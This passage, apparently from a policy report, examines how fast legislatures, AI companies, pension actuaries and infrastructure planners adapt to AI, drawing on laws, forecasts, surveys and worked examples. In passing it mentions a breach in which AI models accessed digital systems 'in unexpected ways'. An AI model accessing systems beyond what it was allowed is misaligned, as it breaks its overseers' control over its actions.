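| Utah's AI law, from opening of session | 3.5 months | Under 1% | 6% |
| California's law, from second bill | 1 year | 2% | 19% |
| US agency rule, average of 16 | 4 years | 6% | 64% |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from first warnings to enforcement | 5 years | 8% | 68% |
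| EU rules for high-risk AI in products, from proposal | 7 years 3 months | 11% | 77% |

The emergency laws of 2008 and 2020 passed quickly, but they mostly spent money through departments and banks that already existed. Regulation after the 2008 financial crisis was much slower. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and it required regulators to write about 390 new rules for banks and markets. Five years later, by the law firm Davis Polk's count, they had finished a little under two thirds of them. An AI safety law would be more like Dodd-Frank than the bank rescue, because someone would have to work out what an adequate safety test is. Waiting for a crisis before passing one therefore looks less safe than the speed of the bank rescue would suggest.

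The fast laws also had faults. The Treasury's three-page draft would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions, and Congress added an inspector general and an oversight panel. Within six weeks of the signing, the Treasury had abandoned the plan to buy mortgage assets and was putting capital into banks instead, which it could do because Congress had defined the assets loosely. In this case the hurried law's vague wording saved it, which is an argument for giving officials discretion in an emergency, though a less capable Treasury could have used it badly.

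The pandemic laws had larger faults. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion of its pandemic loans and grants, about 17% of the total, may have gone to fraudsters, though the agency put the figure far lower. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34% of the money in the largest loan programme went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Many people would still accept these losses to keep firms in business, and governments can recover some stolen money. Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in under a week, and when prosecutors in England and Wales reviewed the first 44 charges under it, they found that all were wrong. A hurried AI rule would fail in other ways, for instance by requiring a test that dangerous models can pass.

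A scandal can shorten the process when a suitable bill is already moving. Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. EU legislators added a ban on such uses of AI to the bill that postponed the high-risk rules, and Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Everybody could recognise the harm and the remedy was a plain prohibition, neither of which would be true of a law on dangerous capabilities.

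### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July breach of Hugging Face, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

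The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and such access is a fair description of what went wrong in July.

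Judged only on speed, this is impressive. If the companies keep to the timetable, minimum standards will be in place about six months after the disclosure, roughly a tenth of the time the EU took to get enforceable rules for the same companies' models.

Much of the Accord's speed comes from leaving out the slow parts. The companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain day but, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The standards are internal, so each company could set its own. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the Accord, whereas the Commission can now fine a company or order its model off the market. American consumer law might apply to a company that advertised an audit it never had, but it would hardly apply to one that left the Accord.

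In an earlier arrangement, seven AI companies agreed with the Biden administration in July 2023 to test their models before release. In the announcement, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration also promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. The order came that October. By the following July, sixteen companies had made the commitments, and agencies reported finishing all the order's 270-day tasks on time, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). But Congress passed no law to make the commitments permanent, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending its requirement that developers report their largest training runs.

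The Accord could still help governments pass a later law faster. The slowest part of the EU's process was working out what compliance means in practice, and auditors who spend 2027 inside six companies will learn a good deal about that. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force. How much the audits help depends on whether the auditors publish enough for a legislature to use, and on whether the Accord removes the pressure to legislate.

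The US government can bind AI companies quickly when a law already gives it the power. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive needed no new statute or comment period. However, Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

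### What experts expect

The directive came two days after LEAP's forecasters finished answering a question about this kind of intervention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The directive didn't count as such a restriction because both models were already on the market.

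Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new enforcement powers and to Anthropic's decision to voluntarily hold back an earlier Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments usually regulate the use of a product after release, and that restraint by companies makes state action seem unnecessary. The Accord gives forecasters who expected a late restriction a better case than they had in June, but the OpenAI breach and the companies' calls for a slowdown probably do more to support those who expected an early one.

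Experts in the same survey also forecast the first event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought such an event 62% likely by 2050 and, if it happens, gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035, which implies overall chances of roughly 16% and 31%. The panel therefore thinks a government is considerably more likely to block a release by 2030 than AI is to cause such an event by 2031. Most of its members evidently don't think governments will need a catastrophe to act, though blocking one release takes far less than running a regulator.

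European specialists were more pessimistic. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and others in two rounds using the Policy Delphi method, designed to bring out disagreement as well as consensus among experts. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Only 9% thought it likely that governments would severely restrict larger models within a few years. The panel was small, only two or three of its members came from industry, and they answered in mid-2024, before the AI Act entered into force.

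In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, assessments and codes of practice, a view that bears directly on the Accord. One cited Britain, where developers had promised the government early access to their models for testing but, according to the respondent, did not provide it.

The panel ranked money and staff for enforcement as most important for keeping the AI Act useful as the technology changes, ahead of the power to amend the rules and well ahead of careful legal definitions. By July 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 employees, including technology specialists, to enforce the rules on general-purpose models across 27 countries. Governments elsewhere could begin hiring such specialists now, since a regulator needs staff who can test a model whatever the eventual rule requires.

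## Do companies plan far enough ahead?

Company directors don't have to fight elections, but listed companies report profits every three months, and critics have complained for decades that this makes managers neglect anything further ahead. The quarter is the shortest of several planning horizons within a firm.

| Horizon | Typical length | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings report | 3 months | Review cycle |
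| Budget | 1 year | Review cycle |
| Strategic plan | 3 to 5 years | Look-ahead |
| Chief executive's time in the job | About 5 years | A limit on look-ahead |
| Servers | 5 to 6 years | Commitment length |
| Data-centre building | Up to 40 years | Commitment length |

The median tenure of chief executives in the S&P 500 share index was 4.8 years in 2022, according to Equilar, which collects data on executive pay. The last two rows give the periods over which big cloud companies write off the cost of equipment and buildings. *Short-termism* means using the timescales in the top rows to make decisions that should be made on those in the bottom rows, as when a manager skips maintenance on a forty-year building to improve one quarter's profit.

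### How short-sighted are they?

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Of those surveyed, 78% would sacrifice some long-term value to keep earnings smooth, and 55% would delay a worthwhile project to meet a quarterly target. The executives also preferred cutting real spending to making legal accounting adjustments. Spending cuts are more harmful, because accounting adjustments leave the research budget alone. However, most of the 78% would accept only a small sacrifice, and just 2% would accept a large one. These are also the executives' stated intentions, which may differ from what they do.

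Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared the actual spending of listed firms with that of private firms of similar size in the same industry, using a database with about 300,000 yearly records of private American firms from 2001 to 2011. In an early version summarised by NYU Stern, private firms invested nearly 10% of their assets each year and listed firms 4%. Private firms also responded 3.4 times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities. The gap was wider in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as we would expect if stock market pressure is the cause. But most private firms are small, so the comparison provides little evidence about companies the size of Microsoft.

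Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison using US corporate tax returns and got the opposite result. Listed firms invested more overall, especially in research and development (R&D), and firms shifted their spending towards R&D after listing. This is probably the better sample, because tax returns cover nearly every American company. R&D also matters more than buildings for most questions about AI.

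A third approach compares listed firms only with one another. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared those that had just met Wall Street's profit forecasts with those that had just missed them. The two groups should be much alike, yet the firms that just met the forecasts had lower R&D growth and less innovation afterwards. Some had presumably trimmed research to meet the forecasts. Managers had a motive to do so, since those who just missed received lower pay.

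Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the effect of earnings targets. In the model, the targets raise the value of firms by about 1% because they discourage managers from spending shareholders' money on their own priorities. But they also slow economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which leaves the economy about 1.5% smaller after thirty years, and they lower social welfare by about 1%. The public loses even though shareholders gain because firms learn from one another's research, so a cut in one firm's R&D hurts others too.

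Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, thinks critics exaggerate corporate short-termism. He recounts for Chicago Booth that they were already accusing American companies of it in the early 1980s. If companies had been neglecting the long term ever since, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits rose for thirty years. Investors have also been willing to fund OpenAI, which lost billions of dollars in 2025.

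Kaplan and Terry can both be right. If short-termism raises the value of firms while other people bear the losses, high profits are not evidence against it. Many AI risks also fall on other people. A developer that cuts safety testing keeps all of the saving, while others would bear most of the harm from an accident. Planning further ahead wouldn't solve this, because a company can foresee harm to strangers and still have little reason to pay to prevent it.

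### Fewer reports

If quarterly reporting makes companies short-sighted, less frequent reporting should help. Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia* describes a study by Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam of firms that regulators required to report more often. The firms cut yearly capital investment by 1.5 to 1.9% of total assets, a large cut compared with the 4% that listed firms invested, according to the NYU Stern figures. However, the rule changes date from 1970 and earlier.

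A newer test comes from Britain, which required companies to report quarterly from 2007 to 2014. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, found no material effect on investment, although financial analysts covered more companies and forecast more accurately while the requirement lasted. The test was mild because companies could publish a short update instead of full accounts, and most kept reporting quarterly after 2014.

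A larger test may now come from the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, proposed on 5 May 2026 to let them file one half-year report instead of three quarterly ones. The SEC estimates that the half-year report would cost about $132,000 a year, compared with $330,000 for the three quarterly ones (Goodwin, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). That is a small saving for a large company, and many firms would still have to prepare quarterly figures for their lenders.

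Goodwin counted more than 63,000 individual letters from the public on the proposal by the 6 July deadline, about 99% of them opposed. By 8 August an accounting professor at Ohio State University had counted over 170,000, with 99.5% opposed, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The SEC was still posting letters at the end of July, which probably explains much of the difference. In Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026), Atkins replies that companies could choose to keep reporting quarterly.

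The SEC has not adopted a final rule on semi-annual reporting. On 24 November, a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Their scepticism seems fair. Quarterly reports are part of a firm's review cycle, and reviewing less often doesn't oblige anyone to look further ahead. Auditors would also check a company's interim accounts once a year instead of three times, so outsiders would take longer to notice trouble.

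### Firms that use AI

Surveys of managers at companies that buy AI cover different time spans. In one that the consultancy McKinsey published in November 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce by at least 3% over the next year, 13% expected their workforce to grow by that much, and 43% expected little change.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how they expected AI to affect their firms over the next three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% in total. That is less than half a percentage point of extra productivity a year, far less than transformative AI would bring. More than 80% had seen no effect on either measure in the previous three years.

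However, an average can hide a small chance of a large gain. An executive who saw a one-in-ten chance of a 14% gain, and no gain otherwise, would also answer 1.4%. The survey predates the events of summer 2026, and executives may have changed their minds since.

The World Economic Forum looked furthest ahead, asking more than 1,000 large employers for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* what they expected by 2030. Of these, 86% expected AI and related technology to transform their business, and about 40% planned to cut staff where AI could automate tasks. Yet overall, the report projected a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide, so these employers evidently meant something milder by "transform" than AI forecasters do.

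None of the three surveys included a question about what a firm would do if AI could take over most of its work, so they can't show whether any firm has a plan for that. Many firms may not need one yet. A shop that pays monthly for an AI assistant can reconsider each month. A law firm that takes on trainees in 2027 has more at stake, because it may hope that some of them will be partners in ten years, and the LEAP experts' figures imply about a 15% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. As with electric motors, redesigning the work takes longer than buying the technology, so a company that waits for proof before it starts the redesign could be late.

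### Firms that build AI

AI developers have given much earlier dates for advanced AI than their customers seem to plan for. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities like a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. On 28 October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail" to meet them.

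OpenAI's March 2028 target is well within the range of outside forecasts, though Altman had every reason to choose an exciting date because it helps with recruiting. Halstead's August figures give about a one-in-four chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, will exist by then, and the AI Futures Project's November dates are earlier still. If an American agency had started writing a rule on the day of Altman's announcement and taken the average four years, it would have finished in October 2029, nineteen months after OpenAI's date.

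Short timelines also affect which safety research a company does. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), gives practical reasons: a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going well and already supports monitors that Anthropic runs.

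Whether an 18-month planning horizon is too short depends on the forecast. Suppose a safety research project helps only if researchers finish it before the milestone, and compare a project that takes 18 months with one that takes five years.

| Forecast | 18-month project ready in time | Five-year project ready in time | How much more valuable the long project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Halstead in August | 71% | 32% | 2.2 times |
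| AGI, LEAP experts | 98% | 92% | 1.06 times |

The team's choice is sensible on Halstead's figures unless a full explanation of neural networks would be more than twice as useful as better monitors, which it might be. Lindsey doesn't think the current tools are reliable enough to be the main defence. There is enough time for both kinds of work on the panel's figures, and a company that dropped the slower research would be making the mistake that critics of quarterly reporting worry about. Universities and governments could reasonably take on the five-year projects, since they don't have a model to release.

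### Chips, leases and bonds

Companies that plan safety research 18 months ahead are signing computing contracts that last far longer. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from the cloud company Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. By the end of November Oracle had committed to $248 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

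If OpenAI doesn't renew, Oracle could owe ten years' rent or more on buildings that it would need to fill with other customers. It will also have to buy new chips, since servers that last six years wear out or fall behind twice during a fifteen-year lease.

Nobody is sure how long the chips will last. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half. These assumptions greatly affect reported profit. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of $5 billion a year. If the chips are worthless after three years, the true expense is $10 billion a year. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of understating their expenses in this way. But Google said around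 the same time that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in full use, which suggests that old chips can be moved to less demanding work.

Meta kept its own commitment shorter. In October 2025 it set up a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta leases the campus for four years at a time, with options to extend, while the bonds that finance it run until 2049. Meta appears to share the risk of the later years with Blue Owl and the bondholders, because it guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first sixteen years. It can leave early, but it may have to pay.

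These contracts carry different risks from a thirty-year pension promise. Rapid progress in AI could make data centres more valuable, so the greater risks to their owners are weak demand, methods that need far less computing, and a government-ordered slowdown. A developer with large fixed payments therefore has a financial reason to oppose the waiting periods that several developers say they want.

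A hypothetical example shows how much that reason can matter. Two developers have each finished a new model and are considering a three-month delay for more safety tests. The delay would cost either one $6 billion in sales. One rents its computers by the month and could save $3 billion by returning some of them during the delay, while the other has a long lease and must pay regardless. For each developer, the delay would cut the chance of a serious accident by 5 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer $80 billion and everyone else $400 billion.

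| $ billion | Monthly rental | Long lease |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | 6 | 6 |
| Rent saved | 3 | 0 |
| Cost of waiting | 3 | 6 |
| Expected accident cost avoided, developer | 4 | 4 |
| Expected accident cost avoided, everybody else | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's choice | Wait | Release |

The second developer releases the model even though waiting would cost $6 billion and prevent $24 billion in expected harm. Both developers ignore the $20 billion of that harm that would fall on other people, but only the second has a lease that leads it to release as a result. A board that signs a fifteen-year lease to get ahead of its rivals may be planning its capital spending far ahead, while giving itself a reason to consider risk only a few months out.

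Real companies have more flexibility than this. The second developer could use its idle computers for the safety tests, and Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Commitments can also be less binding than they sound. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and by February 2026 CNBC was reporting that the company had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. When a developer scales back like this, landlords and lenders may have to absorb part of the loss. Pimco, whose clients include pension funds, bought about $18 billion of the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus.

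## What pension and infrastructure plans assume

The pension funds among Pimco's clients have commitments that outlast any data-centre lease, since someone who starts paying into a pension at 22 may still be drawing it at 92. The people who plan roads, power stations and government encryption also work decades ahead. These planners are rarely short-sighted, but they risk being locked into a thirty-year plan based on an assumption about wages, traffic or codebreaking that AI overturns within ten years.

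### How a 75-year projection works

Every year the trustees of Social Security, the American state pension, publish a projection for the next 75 years. Their actuaries build it in steps:

1. They start with today's population and apply rates of birth, death and migration. In the central case, women eventually have 1.75 children each and life expectancy at birth reaches 81.8 years in 2056.
2. They estimate how many people of each age will want to work, and assume that 4.5% of them will be unemployed.
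3. They project earnings, mainly from the growth of productivity, which is output per hour worked.
4. They apply the payroll tax, which takes 12.4% of earnings up to a yearly limit.
5. They add up the benefits. A new pension reflects the general level of wages when the person retires, and after that it rises only with prices.
6. They compare income with spending over the whole period and express the gap as a share of taxable payroll, the earnings on which people pay the tax.

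Munnell (2026) explains in *Social Security's Financial Outlook* that Congress could pay every promised benefit until 2100 by immediately raising the payroll tax by 4.42 percentage points. If Congress does nothing, the retirement fund's reserves will run out in 2032, and taxes will then cover only 78% of retirement benefits.

*The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) assumes that productivity grows by 2% a year in businesses and on farms, which make up 76% of the economy. It assumes no growth in government and non-profit organisations, because statisticians measure the output of these sectors by what they cost. An AI system that let a public hospital treat twice as many patients with the same staff would therefore not raise measured productivity. The average for the whole economy is 1.63%.

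The actuaries assume that real wages will grow by about 1.14% a year, more slowly than productivity. They subtract 0.05 percentage points from productivity growth for shorter hours, 0.09 because health insurance and other benefits make up a growing share of pay, and 0.35 because consumer prices rise faster than the prices of what the economy produces.

The trustees review these figures every year but can be slow to change them. Until 2026 they assumed that women would eventually have 1.90 children each, although births had been falling since the 2008 financial crisis and the current rate is 1.59. Munnell writes that the trustees knew this but hesitated to act. Lowering the assumption to 1.75 added 0.33% of payroll to the gap. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, expects 1.53, so the trustees may have to lower their assumption again.

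### Where AI enters the projections

The actuaries see an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, as electricity was, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity or for how long. They keep their assumption for productivity growth at 1.63% because it is close to the long-run average, which was 1.60% from 1969 to 2019. Growth from 2007 to 2019 was only 1.20%, and they suggest that AI could help return it to the average. The 1.63% assumption therefore already includes some benefit from AI, though nobody can say how much.

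Using the historical average is a defensible way to forecast 75 years, since it already includes the arrival of computers and the internet. The range around it is harder to defend. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) uses productivity growth of 1.93% a year in its most favourable case and 1.33% in its least favourable. Actual growth was outside that range in both 1948–1973, at 2.78% a year, and 1973–1995, at 1.28%. A 75-year average should vary less than a 25-year one, but a payroll tax has to cover pensions in every decade.

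CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people adopt generative AI. The boost is 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). This adds about 1% to business output over the decade. CBO has published no figure for later years.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which independently forecasts the public finances, looks 50 years ahead. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), the OBR assumes that total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) will grow by 0.8% a year at first and by 1% a year after a decade. It attributes the rise to a growing effect from AI and to the fading costs of Brexit. Since the whole rise is 0.2 percentage points, the OBR too is allowing for a modest effect from AI.

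All three bodies made these assumptions early. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees set theirs in February 2026, according to their *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), months before Amodei reported that AI had begun to speed up AI research. They will review their assumptions again next year.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the American economy. They also described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the five-day jobs, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people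 at most mental and physical tasks.

The table compares the answers with official projections. The trustees' figure is the sum of their rates for productivity, hours and the labour force. The 1.8% and 3.0% figures appear in *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

| Forecast | Annual growth of output |
|---|---|
| Social Security trustees, central case, 2035 to 2100 | 1.7% |
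| CBO, to 2036 | 1.8% |
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% |
| Trump administration, to 2036 | 3.0% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid, by 2050 | 3.5% |

Annual growth of 2.5% rather than 1.7% would leave the economy about 22% larger after 25 years. Even so, the economists' forecast is cautious, given that on average they saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the record of earlier technologies, much the same reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor give.

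Economists and the trustees differ more on employment. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% today. They attribute about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to ageing. The trustees also allow for ageing, but none of their three cases includes a further fall like the one economists attribute to AI. The share of people in the labour force is almost the same in their favourable and unfavourable cases, and the highest long-run unemployment rate they assume is 5.5%.

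Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about when it will arrive. The research they review ranges from Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term to a model by Anton Korinek in which growth could pass 18% a year while wages collapse. A pension actuary who knew when AGI would arrive would still not know which growth rate to use.

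AI is already close to meeting some of the conditions for moderate progress, since the best models can finish some week-long software tasks. But the survey asked about AI as a whole, and robots are a long way from cooking and cleaning in ordinary homes.

### Growth, longer lives and missing wages

Faster growth improves a pension system's finances only modestly. In their latest report, the trustees raised their forecast of annual productivity growth for 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 points, which cut the 75-year gap by 0.10% of payroll. Munnell finds the change unpersuasive, since CBO expects only 1.3% a year over roughly the same decade, against the trustees' 1.62%. If the effect grew in proportion, closing the whole gap would take about 2.2 extra points a year, or productivity growth of 3.8% for ten years. Growth at the pace of the post-war boom would close only about half the gap.

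AI could also help people live longer, which would cost a pension system money. A simplified, invented system shows how the two effects compare. People work for 40 years and then draw a pension for 20, with equal numbers at every age. The pension starts at 40% of the average wage and then rises only with prices. The table gives the share of wages that workers must pay in.

| Case | Real wage growth | Years in retirement | Contribution |
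|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 20 | 18.2% |
| Faster growth | 1.5% | 20 | 17.4% |
| Faster growth and longer lives | 1.5% | 21 | 18.2% |
| AI boom | 3% | 20 | 15.3% |
| AI boom and much longer lives | 3% | 25 | 17.9% |
| The same, with a tenth of wages gone | 3% | 25 | 19.9% |

One extra year of life cancels the benefit of half a percentage point of faster growth. In the last case, wages triple about every 37 years, yet the pension system's finances are worse than at the start because fewer people are earning those wages.

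Growth helps in this example only because pensions already in payment don't keep up with wages. If they did, the contribution at the start would be 20% and faster growth wouldn't change it. Public finances as a whole work similarly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of total factor productivity growth in American businesses would lower federal debt after thirty years by 39% of GDP, offsetting about half of its projected rise. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this as a continuation of current policy, since retirees would fall further behind workers and public services behind private ones.

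The OBR's figures for Britain depend on the same choice. An extra 0.3 points of growth would reduce debt by about 120% of GDP by the mid-2070s, but most of that reduction would disappear if public spending grew as fast as the economy. David Miles, a member of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee, told peers that holding debt steady would take productivity growth of about 2.2% a year, compared with 1.4% in the baseline, and that governments "would have to not spend it all" (the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)).

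In Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a once-in-a-generation surge in productivity cuts the American deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives, support for people who lose their jobs, higher interest rates, an AI arms race and a shift of income from wages to lightly taxed profits could offset more than half of this improvement.

The shift to profits is the most awkward of these for Social Security, which taxes wages but not profits. Workers received an estimated 58.0% of American output in 2025. The trustees expect that share to rise to 61.2% by 2035 and stay there, close to its average since 1969. If it stayed at 58%, wages would be about 5% lower than the trustees expect. Spending in 2040 would then be about 17.1% of payroll instead of 16.2%. The increase would be slightly smaller if we count the lower pensions of people who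 retired on lower wages. This effect is far larger than that of the productivity revision, and AI could cause it just by keeping the share from recovering.

Few published tests cover the full range of outcomes AI could bring. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* models four unfavourable changes for 2027 to 2036, the worst of which adds $379 billion, or less than 2%, to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion. In 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2 trillion oil fund, estimated that the fund could lose about a third of its value in an "AI correction", in which investors lose faith in the technology. That is a useful test of AI disappointing investors, but a pension fund also needs to know what happens if AI succeeds, AI shares soar, the fund's members live to 95 and half of the employers that pay into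 it need fewer staff.

### Roads for cars that drive themselves

American law requires the planning bodies of large urban areas to write transport plans that look at least 20 years ahead and to revise them every four or five years. Erick Guerra, a planning scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, examined the plans of the 25 largest metropolitan areas for *Planning for Cars That Drive Themselves* (2016). Only one mentioned self-driving cars, though Google had been testing them on public roads since 2009.

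The planners Guerra interviewed knew about self-driving cars but left them out of their plans because they couldn't tell what effects the cars would have or how those effects should change their choice of projects. Self-driving cars might travel closer together and so need fewer lanes, or they might make long commutes so pleasant that people drive far more and need extra lanes. Mentioning the technology in a plan would therefore do little to help a planner decide whether to widen a road.

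Later studies found some progress. Yonah Freemark, Anne Hudson and Jinhua Zhao reviewed the plans of the 25 largest cities and surveyed local officials for *Are Cities Prepared for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2019). They found that few local governments had started planning for self-driving cars, and that bigger and faster-growing cities were more likely to be prepared. By 2021, when Devon McAslan and colleagues examined regional plans again, self-driving cars had become a common subject, but firm policies were still rare.

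Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That was within the first quarter of the period that Guerra's plans covered. Driverless cars have had only slight effects on traffic, and planners have since had at least two chances to revise, so leaving driverless cars out has probably done little harm so far. It would do more harm in a plan for a tunnel or a multi-storey car park, which a city can't revise after four years.

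### Power plants and yearly forecasts

Electricity planners, by contrast, have plenty of AI forecasts, but the forecasts keep changing. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, adds up American utilities' forecasts of growth in peak demand over the next five years. The total rose from 23 gigawatts in 2022 to 128 in 2024 and 166 in 2025, with data centres the biggest reason for the increase. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Equipment ordered to match the 2022 forecast would cover about a seventh of the growth forecast in 2025.

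Power plants and lines take much longer than a year to build.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Connecting a new US power plant to the grid, for plants finished in 2023 | About 5 years |
| High-voltage line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Connecting a large data centre in northern Virginia, 2024 | Up to 7 years |
| Delivery and installation of a gas turbine ordered in 2025 | Up to 7 years |
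| Two new reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, from licence application | 16 years |

The figures for data centres and power lines come from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The figure for new plants comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks projects waiting to join the grid. In 2008 the wait was less than two years. Most of the projects in the queue never get built.

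A data centre can therefore be ready years before its power supply, an ordinary case of responding late. But building power supply early risks locking utilities into plants they turn out not to need. In the early 1970s American utilities committed to too many plants because they assumed that demand would keep growing by about 7% a year. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington state defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors that it never finished.

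Forecasts of computing's electricity demand have also produced false alarms. In 1999 a *Forbes* article predicted that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade or so. Eric Masanet and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2020 that data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more energy, because their equipment became much more efficient. AI has since ended that period of flat demand. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 415 they used in 2024. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, a difference equal to the annual output of more than a hundred large nuclear reactors.

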